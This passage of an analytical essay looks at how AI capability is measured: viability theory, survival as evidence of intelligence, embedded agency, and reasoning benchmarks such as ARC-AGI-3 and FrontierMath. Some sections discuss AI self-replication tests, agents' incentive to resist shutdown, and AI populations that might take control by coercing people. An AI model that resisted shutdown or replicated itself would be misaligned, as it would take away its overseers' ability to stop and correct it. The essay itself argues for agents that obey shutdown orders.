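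Survival then means that no essential variable leaves its limits, and behavior is *adaptive* if it keeps them there. Ashby's main example is blood glucose, which should stay between roughly 0.06% and 0.18%. When it falls too low, appetite rises and the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline, which makes the liver release stored sugar. When it rises too high, insulin makes the liver remove sugar from the blood, the muscles and skin take some up, and the kidneys excrete the excess.

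Ashby rejected the more obvious definition, that behavior is adaptive if the animal "responds correctly" to a stimulus, because "correctly" can only mean whatever the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do. An exam with an answer key likewise defines "correct" as whatever the examiner thinks the answer should be. This is harmless in arithmetic, because the key is right. Nobody has an answer key for a month of running a business, but a definition based on limits still applies.

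But Ashby's theory also shows why survival is weak evidence about the agent alone. He proved that stability is a property of a whole system, not of its parts. Joining two stable systems can produce an unstable one, and two unstable systems can also form a stable one. A cautious ordering agent and a cautious supplier might each behave sensibly but still cause a shortage because each waits for the other to commit. If the bakery fails, it is a failure of the combination of agent, harness, supplier and market.

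It is also unclear what has to survive. In lecture notes on Ashby, Di Paolo (2006) describes an organism outside its limits as facing disintegration or a loss of identity. An animal's identity is rarely in doubt, but an AI agent's can be. If the bakery's owner replaces the model behind the agent with a newer one and keeps all the agent's notes, the bakery survives, but whether the agent does depends partly on how we define the agent.

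### The viability kernel

Being within the limits today doesn't guarantee staying within them. Suppose the bakery has $500, owes $900 in rent in three days, and can earn at most $100 a day. Its cash is positive, so it is still within the limits, but it can have at most $800 by the due date, so any agent that takes over now will fail, however good it is.

Viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in *Viability Theory*, separates hopeless positions like this one from those that an agent can still save. The central idea is the *viability kernel*, the set of starting states from which at least one course of action stays within the limits forever. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin write it as

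$$\mathrm{Viab}(K) = \{\,x \in K \;\mid\; \exists u,\ \forall t \ge 0,\ \varphi(t,x,u) \in K\,\}$$

where

- $K$ is the set of permitted states, for example all those in which the bakery has money and a licence;
- $x$ is the starting state;
- $u$ is a course of action, specified for all future times;
- $\varphi(t,x,u)$ is the state that the system reaches at time $t$ if it starts at $x$ and follows $u$.

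A state $x$ is in the kernel if it is permitted and some $u$ keeps the system in $K$ at every later time. The bakery with the rent bill is in $K$ but outside the kernel.

Staying viable requires less than finding the best course of action, which takes enough knowledge of the future to score whole courses against each other. An agent only needs to keep some acceptable course open, and it can change its mind as it learns more. A shopkeeper acts on this principle when she turns down a slightly profitable contract because it would tie up all her cash.

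The kernel describes the situation, since it depends only on whether a course of action that leads to survival exists. A real agent will miss some of these courses of action, so the states from which it survives form a smaller set inside the kernel. The gap between the two sets would be a fair measure of the agent's shortcomings, because it leaves out starting states from which no agent could survive. But measuring the gap requires calculating the kernel, which is feasible for a small model of a bakery but not for a real street with customers.

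The formula also assumes that each course of action leads to only one future. If chance affects the outcome, a long enough run of bad days will exhaust any finite reserve, so one can only calculate the probability of survival, not guarantee it.

### Equal skill, unequal survival

Suppose an agent runs a business that starts with a reserve of $R$ units of money. Each day the reserve rises by 2 with probability 0.4 and falls by 1 with probability 0.6. The average gain is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1, or 0.2 a day, so the business is profitable. It closes for good if the reserve reaches zero.

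Let $q$ be the probability that the reserve ever falls one unit below where it is now. This happens at once with probability 0.6. With probability 0.4 the reserve first rises by 2, and then it has to lose three units, one after another, which has probability $q^3$. So

$$q = 0.6 + 0.4\,q^3$$

One solution is $q = 1$, which applies only to a business that doesn't make money on average. The other positive solution, $(\sqrt{7}-1)/2$ or about 0.823, applies here. To be ruined, the agent must lose one unit $R$ times over, so the chance of eventual ruin is about $0.823^R$. This is 14% with a reserve of 10 and 0.3% with a reserve of 30.

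The two agents make identical decisions and face identical odds each day, but one is nearly fifty times as likely to fail because its owner gave it less money.

A better agent can even look worse if it has a smaller reserve. An agent that had a good day half of the time would gain 0.5 a day on average, two and a half times as much as the weaker agent, and its $q$ is about 0.618. With a reserve of 3, it fails 24% of the time, more often than the weaker agent does with a reserve of 10.

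The length of the test matters too. Among agents that start with a reserve of 10, only about 6% have failed by day 30, so a one-month trial would miss more than half of the eventual failures. It could also pass agents that are certain to fail eventually. An agent that has good days only 30% of the time loses 0.1 a day on average, but with a reserve of 30 it lasts an average of 300 days. Whoever designs a simulated business chooses the opening balance and the closing date, and those choices can decide the result.

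Survival still carries some information about skill. An agent that loses money on average will eventually fail, however large its reserve, and with equal reserves the better agent fails less often. The example also has both agents behave the same way whether they have 30 units or one. A sensible manager would cut costs and take fewer risks as the reserve ran low, much as falling glucose stimulates appetite. That response is a better sign of skill than when the money ran out, because a tester can look for it in every run, including those that failed through bad luck.

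### An agent that its world can destroy

Legg and Hutter's formula can't express any of this, because the agent it scores stands outside its environment. The environment can withhold rewards but can't shut the agent down. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) observed that such an agent is in effect immortal, and they rebuilt the measure in stages so that the agent can die.

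Orseau and Ring began with computing time. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the older measure, would compute forever and never take an action. Stuart Russell's earlier proposal deals with this by running the agent's program on a particular machine for a fixed time per step. If the program hasn't chosen an action when the time is up, the machine supplies a default one. Orseau and Ring combined Russell's proposal with the older measure and let the program rewrite itself, so that at each step it produces both an action and the program that will run next.

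Then they moved the agent's code and memory into the environment. The agent now only proposes its next program, and the environment may accept the proposal, corrupt it or erase it. One consequence is that no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent, there is a possible environment that recognises its code and gives it no reward while rewarding every other agent.

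Finally they had the environment do the computing as well, so the agent gets only as much processing as its surroundings provide. At this point actions and observations drop out of the formula, because both are simply changes in a world that includes the agent:

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

- $\pi_t$ is the agent at step $t$, both program and memory, $\pi_{<t}$ is its history before that step, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the history including it;
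- $\rho$ is the probability that the environment turns the agent into $\pi_t$, given that history;
- $u$ is the utility, between 0 and 1, that an evaluator assigns to the history so far;
- $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$, and the weights add up to 1.

The most intelligent agent is the starting program with the highest expected value among those no longer than some fixed number of bits. Its designers choose only that program, and the world determines everything that happens afterwards, including whether anything recognisable as the agent still exists.

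Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a small square of cells that contains a pattern they call its heart. Utility is 1 for every step in which the heart is intact and 0 otherwise, so the best starting square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. Other patterns drift across the grid and can destroy the heart on contact. Given enough room, the best agent might have to learn about its surroundings and dodge these patterns.

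Intelligence and survival coincide in this example only because of the utility function. In another of their examples, the utility function counts the live cells in the entire grid, so an agent might do best by destroying itself in a way that fills the grid with life. Survival matters in their framework only to the extent that a destroyed agent can no longer bring about whatever the evaluator values, so the framework does not define intelligence as survival.

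The measure is no easier to use than its predecessor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the measure gives no way to work out $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into $\rho$, since it is the universe we live in. The measure has been more useful for showing what earlier theories got wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) extends the criticism to most current theories of rational agency, which it calls dualistic because they require an agent larger than its environment, whereas any real agent is smaller than its environment and made of similar parts. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models the environment as a universal computer that runs the agent as one of its programs, and describes the agent's abilities by the length of the program needed to reproduce the agent's behavior.

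Building such an agent raises a problem that measuring one does not. As the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014) reported, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares accepted that embedding fits the real world better, but found problems when a self-modifying agent reasons about its future versions. In one model based on formal logic, simple approaches let the agent put off an important task forever. Orseau and Ring's measure only compares how agents turn out, so an agent that procrastinates would get a low score.

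### Does survival show ability?

The oldest objection is that many things survive without being intelligent. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) notes that *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, while horseshoe crabs have changed little in over 450 million years and cyanobacteria have existed for at least 2.7 billion. Mass extinctions, he adds, have not favoured species with better brains, and intelligence may even be the only survival strategy that creates new ways for a species to go extinct.

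The comparison is uneven, since *Homo sapiens* is one species and "horseshoe crabs" covers several genera. A lineage can also last while its members die in enormous numbers, but somebody with one bakery needs that bakery to survive. Klotz himself cites a study in which birds with relatively large brains had lower death rates in the wild, apparently because they coped better with new problems.

These replies defend the value of intelligence more than they support the proposed definition. Klotz chose persistence as his measure partly because it doesn't depend on how clever a species is. That makes it a fair way to test whether intelligence helps a species persist, but also a poor way to measure intelligence. Ashby's thermostat, for example, keeps a bath within limits for years and can do nothing else.

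A defender can repair the definition by requiring the agent to stay viable under many different disturbances, including ones its designers didn't foresee. The thermostat then fails because it can't cope with an unplugged heater. But whether an agent counts as capable now depends mostly on which disturbances are chosen. Legg and Hutter had the same problem with choosing environments, and Chollet had it with choosing tasks.

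It is just as easy to find systems that are capable but don't survive. A program might prove an important theorem in an hour, and its owner might then delete it. The program would score badly on any measure of survival, but its proof would still be correct. Its dependence on people to keep the power on would have no bearing on its reasoning either.

A better reply uses another concept from viability theory, the *capture basin*. Monnet and colleagues define it, alongside the kernel, as the set of states from which a system can reach a target while staying within its limits on the way. Proving a theorem is a capture problem, because the prover has to last only until the proof is done. Running a bakery is a viability problem, because the business has to keep going. Many real jobs combine the two, like a building project that must finish by spring without running out of cash before then. So staying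 viable can't define capability in general, but it is part of what capability means when the task has no natural end.

The capability to persist also differs from the propensity to try. One agent might be able to keep itself running but shut down promptly when told to, while another might try to avoid shutdown and fail. In the cellular automaton, the best starting pattern protects its heart but need not contain any representation of the goal. Orseau and Ring state that the utility function is part of how the evaluator scores the agent and need not appear inside the agent.

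An agent's ability to keep running and its tendency to do so are harder to separate in practice than in theory. An agent with almost any long-running goal has some reason to stay switched on, since it can't finish the work otherwise. A leaderboard that ranked agents by days survived would reward developers for training agents that are hard to stop. To avoid this, a tester can tell the agent to keep an operation going and score how well it does so as capability, then check separately what it does when nobody has asked it to persist or when somebody orders it to stop. An agent that obeys a shutdown order should lose no marks for it.

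### How far can AI systems maintain themselves?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the best-known tests of self-maintenance in the strict sense. It studies this because an AI system that could copy itself across the internet would be hard to control. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* groups the institute's autonomy tests into three categories: precursors to hazardous skills, simplified AI research and development, and simplified self-replication. Its self-replication benchmark, RepliBench, separately tests the abilities a model would need to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power independently.

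Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success rates on the self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI published RepliBench results for the five best models as of the third quarter of 2025. Models also became better at working alone in general over much the same period, going from completing under 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 to over 40%. The higher self-replication scores may therefore come largely from greater all-round competence.

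A 60% success rate on these tests does not mean a 60% chance of replicating. AISI stresses that the improvements occurred only in controlled, simplified environments, and the abilities also have to work in sequence. If replication took four steps and a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. Retries would raise that figure, and being caught would lower it. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because they struggled to get and keep access to new computing resources. It had no evidence at that time of models trying to replicate spontaneously. That finding is about propensity, so higher scores would not change it. The models are now about a year old, so the scores probably understate what current ones can do.

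Maintaining a copy is also different from making one. A copy on a rented server runs until the rent is due, and then, like the bakery, it has to cover its costs. The difficulty AISI noticed in keeping access is the part of its result most directly relevant to viability.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) tries to include maintenance in a general scale of autonomy, which runs from fixed office automation to full AGI and beyond. A system's level depends partly on its scores on ten axes, including planning, memory, self-revision and economic throughput, combined in a weighted geometric mean. It also depends on how fast the system improves per unit of resources it invests on its own initiative. Chojecki adds two properties that he calls closure, one for maintenance and one for expansion. The maintenance property concerns whether a system keeps working as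 the websites and software around it change.

The memory axis is the most immediately useful part, because it measures retention, which tests of quick learning miss. The tester measures performance again after various delays and estimates how long it takes to fall by half. Suppose seven days is the shortest acceptable half-life. An agent whose performance halves in seven days scores 0.37 for retention, one that takes fourteen days scores 0.61, and one that never forgets scores 1.

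The scale as a whole is a proposal, though. Chojecki's experiments are synthetic, so they illustrate how systems would map onto the scale but don't show that its levels predict anything. He also proves that a level 3 agent will become superintelligent if it satisfies certain conditions, but the proof can't establish whether any real agent satisfies them. The geometric mean is also very sensitive near zero, as Fourati's measure is.

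The most demanding version of self-maintenance applies to a whole population of AI systems. An early 2026 post in *Planned Obsolescence*, the newsletter that Ajeya Cotra edits, proposes it as a clearer milestone than AGI. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. The systems would have to keep power stations and data centers running and maintain the robots that do the repairs. To grow, they would also need to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build new plants, and eventually find substitutes for whatever ran out.

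Asking this of a population is fairer than asking it of one agent, because no person or company is self-sufficient in this sense either. Both rely on others for food, power and spare parts.

The milestone measures deployment as well as capability. If the same AI systems existed in two worlds, and only one had handed its power stations over to robots, only that world might meet the definition. The *Planned Obsolescence* post treats this as an advantage because it expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own production within a couple of years of being able to. It therefore forecasts that a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. These figures don't come from a model, and they depend heavily on the assumption about speed. Building a chip factory is very different from writing software, since it involves physical steps, such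 as letting concrete set, that take time however much a company hurries.

The milestone is clearly useful for thinking about catastrophe, because AI systems that killed everyone before they could sustain themselves would soon stop running too. It would be a poor warning sign, though, because, by the post's own account, AI systems might take control while still relying on persuading or coercing people to do physical work. The post also predicts a long ambiguous period in which people still do a few scattered jobs and nobody knows whether the system could manage without them.

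## What do tests of reasoning and planning measure?

Reasoning tests are appealing in large part because their answers are easy to check. A computer can verify in a fraction of a second that a model has coloured a grid correctly, while people may argue for years about whether AI systems could run a power station unaided. Test designers also have to make sure that the problems are hard because of the reasoning they require.

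### Inferring a rule from a few grids

Chollet built ARC-AGI-1 to go with his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Suppose the first pair shows a red outline that turns yellow inside, and the second shows two outlines, but only the one without a gap is filled in. The rule is probably "fill closed shapes", and a new grid containing a spiral would test whether the test taker had understood it.

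*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks with usually three example pairs, grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, ten colours, and two attempts at each answer. The rules rely only on ideas that children pick up before about age four, for example that objects persist and that some shapes have an inside. Every task has its own rule, so practising on old tasks should not help much.

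ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the first version's format but requires several steps of reasoning. People need about 30 seconds for a task in the first version and about 300 seconds for one in the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper introducing its third test. ARC Prize kept a task in ARC-AGI-2 only if at least two members of the public had solved it.

Making language models larger did little for their scores on ARC-AGI-1. The scores rose in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering, which suggests that the puzzles detect something other than stored knowledge. But an ARC score also reflects how much somebody was willing to spend. In late 2025 the company Poetiq put Gemini 3 Pro in a harness that repeatedly checked and revised its answers. As Chollet and colleagues report, this raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31%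 to 54%, and the cost of each task from $0.81 to $31. (Newer models have since scored much higher.)

### Research mathematics with short answers

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests specialist knowledge as well as reasoning. Mathematicians write new problems and keep most of them unpublished. Each has a definite answer, often a large number, that a program can check and nobody is likely to guess. The hardest problems, in Tier 4, resemble short research projects.

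Mathematics tests that grade only the final answer don't measure the ability to prove it. A model that extrapolates correctly from a pattern in small cases gets the same mark as one that could prove the pattern holds, although a journal would treat the first model's result as a conjecture. Each test problem is also known to have an answer that somebody has already found, which mathematicians can't count on in their own research.

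OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on version 2 of Tier 4, which has only 43 problems, so Astra missed about one. When OpenAI revised its launch page, Claude Fable 5.1's score changed from 78% to 83%, a difference of only about two problems.

Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) accompanied an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems matter more as models improve. If the answer key is wrong for four of 43 problems, the score of a model that can solve only two of the others will hardly be affected. But a perfect mathematician would score 91%, and readers would wrongly conclude there was still room for improvement.

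### Moving blocks in the right order

Planning tests require a system to produce a sequence of actions. The best-known one for language models is PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University introduced in 2022. Many of its problems come from Blocksworld, an old exercise in AI research in which a hand moves blocks around a table. The hand can hold one block at a time and pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it.

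Suppose block C is on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A correct plan is:

1. Take C off A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

A planner that handles the two parts of the goal one at a time fails on this simple-looking problem. If it puts A on B first, B is under A and can't go onto C. If it puts B on C first, A is stuck at the bottom of the pile. The planner has to start by moving C off A, which neither part of the goal mentions, and then put B on C and A on B.

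A program simulates the plan and accepts any plan that follows the rules and leaves the blocks in the right place. PlanBench has a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, that replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words. The logic is identical, so a model that works out the consequences of each action should do about as well on both. In 2024 Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems but only 52.8% of the disguised ones. A year later *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, found GPT-5 competitive with a strong conventional planning program on standard problems from several domains. Disguising the problems still lowered its performance, though by less than for earlier models. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so these results don't show the limits of current models.

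Blocksworld tests planning without uncertainty. The planner knows where everything is, and every action has exactly the expected effect. Failures can therefore be attributed to the plan rather than to chance, but a perfect score doesn't show what the planner would do if something went wrong halfway through.

### One score from many benchmarks

Someone who wants to know how fast AI is improving can't simply average these tests. A gain of ten points may be trivial on one and remarkable on another, and few models have taken all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time. It borrows the idea from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who took different papers. The equation is

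$$s_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where

- $s_{m,b}$ is the score, between 0 and 1, that the equation predicts for model $m$ on benchmark $b$;
- $C_m$ is the model's ability;
- $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model would score 50%;
- $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with ability.

Take two models with abilities of 1 and 3, and three benchmarks that all have a slope of 1:

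| Benchmark | Difficulty | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −4 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 0.6 |
| Medium | 2 | 27% | 73% | 46 |
| Hard | 6 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 4 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but the easy benchmark alone would make the models look equal, and the medium one alone would make the gap look like a major advance in the field.

Epoch has to work in the other direction, from scores to abilities. For a score $s$, the model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty equals $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ divided by the slope. On the medium benchmark this gives −1 for the weaker model and +1 for the stronger one, so their abilities are 2 units apart. With many models and benchmarks, a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would not change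 any predicted score, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests they did take. It also remains usable as new benchmarks replace saturated ones. But it assumes that a single number can describe a model. Two models can have the same index even if one is very good at mathematics and poor at using software and the other is the reverse. The index also doesn't directly measure how long a model can keep working, even if it is related to tests that do.

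### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to find out what the problem is before solving it. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. ARC Prize tells the model only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to submit a move.

In a hypothetical game that gets harder with each level, the player first discovers that the keys move a blue square. On the second level, the player discovers that the square pushes grey blocks. On the third, a door opens only when two grey blocks rest on matching marks, so the player has to combine both earlier discoveries with a new one. ARC Prize divides the abilities involved into exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting a goal, and planning and carrying out a route to it.

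The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes several precautions against success by luck or prior knowledge. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. Random play should beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except on opening levels, which serve as tutorials. In one game, random play beats the first level once in 355 attempts. The designers consider two games too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

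The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that writes programs to model unfamiliar games. Another 55 games are semi-private and are used to test commercial models, and 55 more are fully private and are for ARC Prize's competition. ARC Prize scheduled the 2026 results announcement for December 4.

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games applies to people as a group; a typical person can't solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

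### Scoring by the number of actions

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, ARC Prize takes the people who finished it and uses the middle one's number of actions as the human baseline. If $h_l$ is that baseline for level $l$ and $a_l$ is the agent's number of actions, the level score is

$$S_l = \min\!\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^{2}\right)$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. An unfinished level gets zero. (The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the paper's text gives a maximum of 115%. So does *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual harness for the games.)

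Later levels count for more. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent finishes the first $k$, the game score is

$$E = \min\!\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first fraction is a ceiling that stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. The second is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The final result is the average over all games.

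Suppose a game has five levels with a human baseline of 10 actions each. An agent finishes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and about 6%, and the weighted average across all five levels is about 11%. If it had matched the human baseline on those three levels, it would have scored 40%. A test that measured only the share of levels finished would give it 60% in both cases.

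Squaring discourages an agent from trying everything until something works, but it also makes progress look more sudden. If a model improved from a tenth of human efficiency to full human efficiency on the same levels, its score would rise from 1% to 100%. The very low scores of early 2026 therefore don't mean that the models had almost no relevant ability.

On its highest reasoning setting in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games. It now describes the pattern as closer to binary, meaning that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. If that is right, the score mostly measures whether a model works out the game at all.

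At least some of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 probably also comes from its visual format. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games that likewise withhold their rules, included a test of text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level of all five, though its preview version had scored only 0.40% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. The comparison is loose, because some of the spatial logic was lost in translation into text and the text versions did not require human efficiency. ARC Prize argues that perceiving the grid is not the obstacle, since one model went from 0% to 97% on a game when researchers gave it a suitable harness. But that harness let the model write code to examine the grids, so it may have helped with perception as well as strategy.

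### From under 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 about 30%, and Astra, in September, 62.7%. These scores all come from the harness that ARC Prize now calls Standard. Astra also scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness:

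| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI's launch table lists Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the scores come from different harnesses and that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, still an eightfold increase.

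The Standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every action and keeps only its visible reply. Once the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest part. This is a little like a chess team replacing its player after every move with someone equally good, who gets the record of the game and any notes the last player left.

The Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning and summarises old history, so the model doesn't have to work out the game again each turn. On the combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and took less than a third of the time.

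This explanation fits an odd result in the Standard column, where Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but a model that can't reason privately may do more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness preserves. If so, low effort could hurt by moving useful reasoning out of the reply and into private reasoning that gets lost.

### Does preserved reasoning belong to the capability?

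OpenAI argues that it does. The company trains its models to refer back to their earlier reasoning, and its products let them do so. When OpenAI turned on preserved reasoning and summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The comparison with people also favours OpenAI's view, because ARC Prize's human testers had no notepad but kept their memory between moves.

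ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it provides all the information a player needs and lets the model decide what to write down. A system that understands a game should be able to leave itself an adequate note. Outsiders also can't read the reasoning that the companies' own memory features preserve.

ARC Prize has also objected to harnesses more generally, arguing that they can bring human intelligence into the test. Its best evidence is that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. That is a good argument against harnesses tailored to particular games, but a weak one against a general memory setting. According to the blog Noqta, Chollet made the same distinction, ruling out harnesses made to solve the benchmark but accepting general-purpose settings that are open to every customer.

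OpenAI has the better argument if the goal is to assess what a deployed system can do. Remembering why you tried something is part of learning a game, and a general memory feature contains no hints about how to win. It would be odd to exclude that feature and then compare the system with people, who can remember their reasons.

But TNW's headline goes too far the other way by crediting the result to the harness instead of the model. Sol had the same two kinds of memory in OpenAI's experiment and scored only 38.3%, while Astra never scored below 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. The experiments used different sets of games, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but memory alone doesn't produce a score near 100%.

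The Standard score still shows how well a model performs when its knowledge has to pass through written notes, as it must in any work that outlasts a single context window or moves from one agent to another. Astra's drop from 98.6% to 62.7% at maximum effort suggests that it leaves things it later needs out of its notes, or that it can't make full use of what it has written.

Scores reported by groups other than ARC Prize need more caution. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. Outsiders can normally run only the public games, and a high score on those proves little by itself, because ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves.

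### Saturated and contaminated tests

Astra's results show how saturation makes a test less useful for comparing effort settings. In the Standard harness, scores rise steadily from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, so the test distinguishes the settings. The same games are saturated in the Provider Adapter, where all six scores lie between 96.7% and 99.9% and high effort beats maximum. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than average several, so there is no good reason to expect this ranking to hold in a second run.

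Contamination means that a model has learned from a test's own items or from very similar ones. ARC Prize found a sign of it while checking Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2. The prompt presented the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or list any colours, but the model's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC puzzles do. The model had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material in training.

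This is more likely to mean that Gemini had trained on similar puzzles than that it had memorised the answers, which ARC Prize keeps private. Keeping the answers private can't prevent such training, because a company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. A new puzzle will then resemble something the model has practised, and the test will measure preparation more than the ability to adapt. ARC Prize believes this has happened to its first two tests, though it leaves open whether the companies intended it.

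ARC-AGI-3 therefore has far more private games than public ones, and the private games use different mechanics. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the public games easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy calls them harder. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones using ARC Prize's harness, which fits the paper's description better. Until ARC Prize resolves this contradiction, the average person's 48% on the public games is not a reliable baseline for Astra's 62.7% on the semi-private ones.

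Other organisations have turned to secret questions. In late October 2026, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index changed to a version with many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. According to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight, and Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead a day later. One possible reason for the fall is that the models had already seen the old questions. But the new tasks are also of a different kind, so a model that had seen neither set could still score lower on the new one if it handles ambiguity poorly.

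### What a bounded test can establish

A good reasoning test can show that a system solved a problem it had not seen before, under conditions that others can reproduce. The results are comparable because every system faces the same problems, and one unlucky failure doesn't affect the rest of the test because the problems are independent. A tester can give the same Blocksworld problem to fifty models, whereas nobody can restart a real business from the same point with a different manager.

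However, repeating runs is cheap only for small problems. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. All twelve runs in the table above cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. Single runs at that price don't show how much results vary between runs.

The controls that make these results comparable also remove much of what makes long work difficult. Every problem has a solution, and the correct answer doesn't change while the model is working. In ARC-AGI-3, a player who makes mistakes in a level can reset it, which only adds some extra actions. The tests also leave out customers who change their minds, suppliers who fail to deliver, and decisions about whether a task is still worth doing.

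Confusion followed Astra's success, although ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI". For its next benchmarks, ARC Prize is considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves and innovate in open-ended ways. Those abilities would be harder to score, since nobody can write an answer key for an invention in advance.

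## What does a task-completion time horizon measure?

A game in ARC-AGI-3 takes a person about ten minutes, so even a perfect score reveals little about work that takes a day. Studying longer work requires longer tasks and a common scale to put them on. The best-known scale is the "time horizon", which the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

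Hours are easier to picture than a percentage score on an unfamiliar test. The scale also has no maximum, so testers can extend it by adding longer tasks. But the hours are easy to misread, so it helps to know how METR calculates them.

### From tasks to hours

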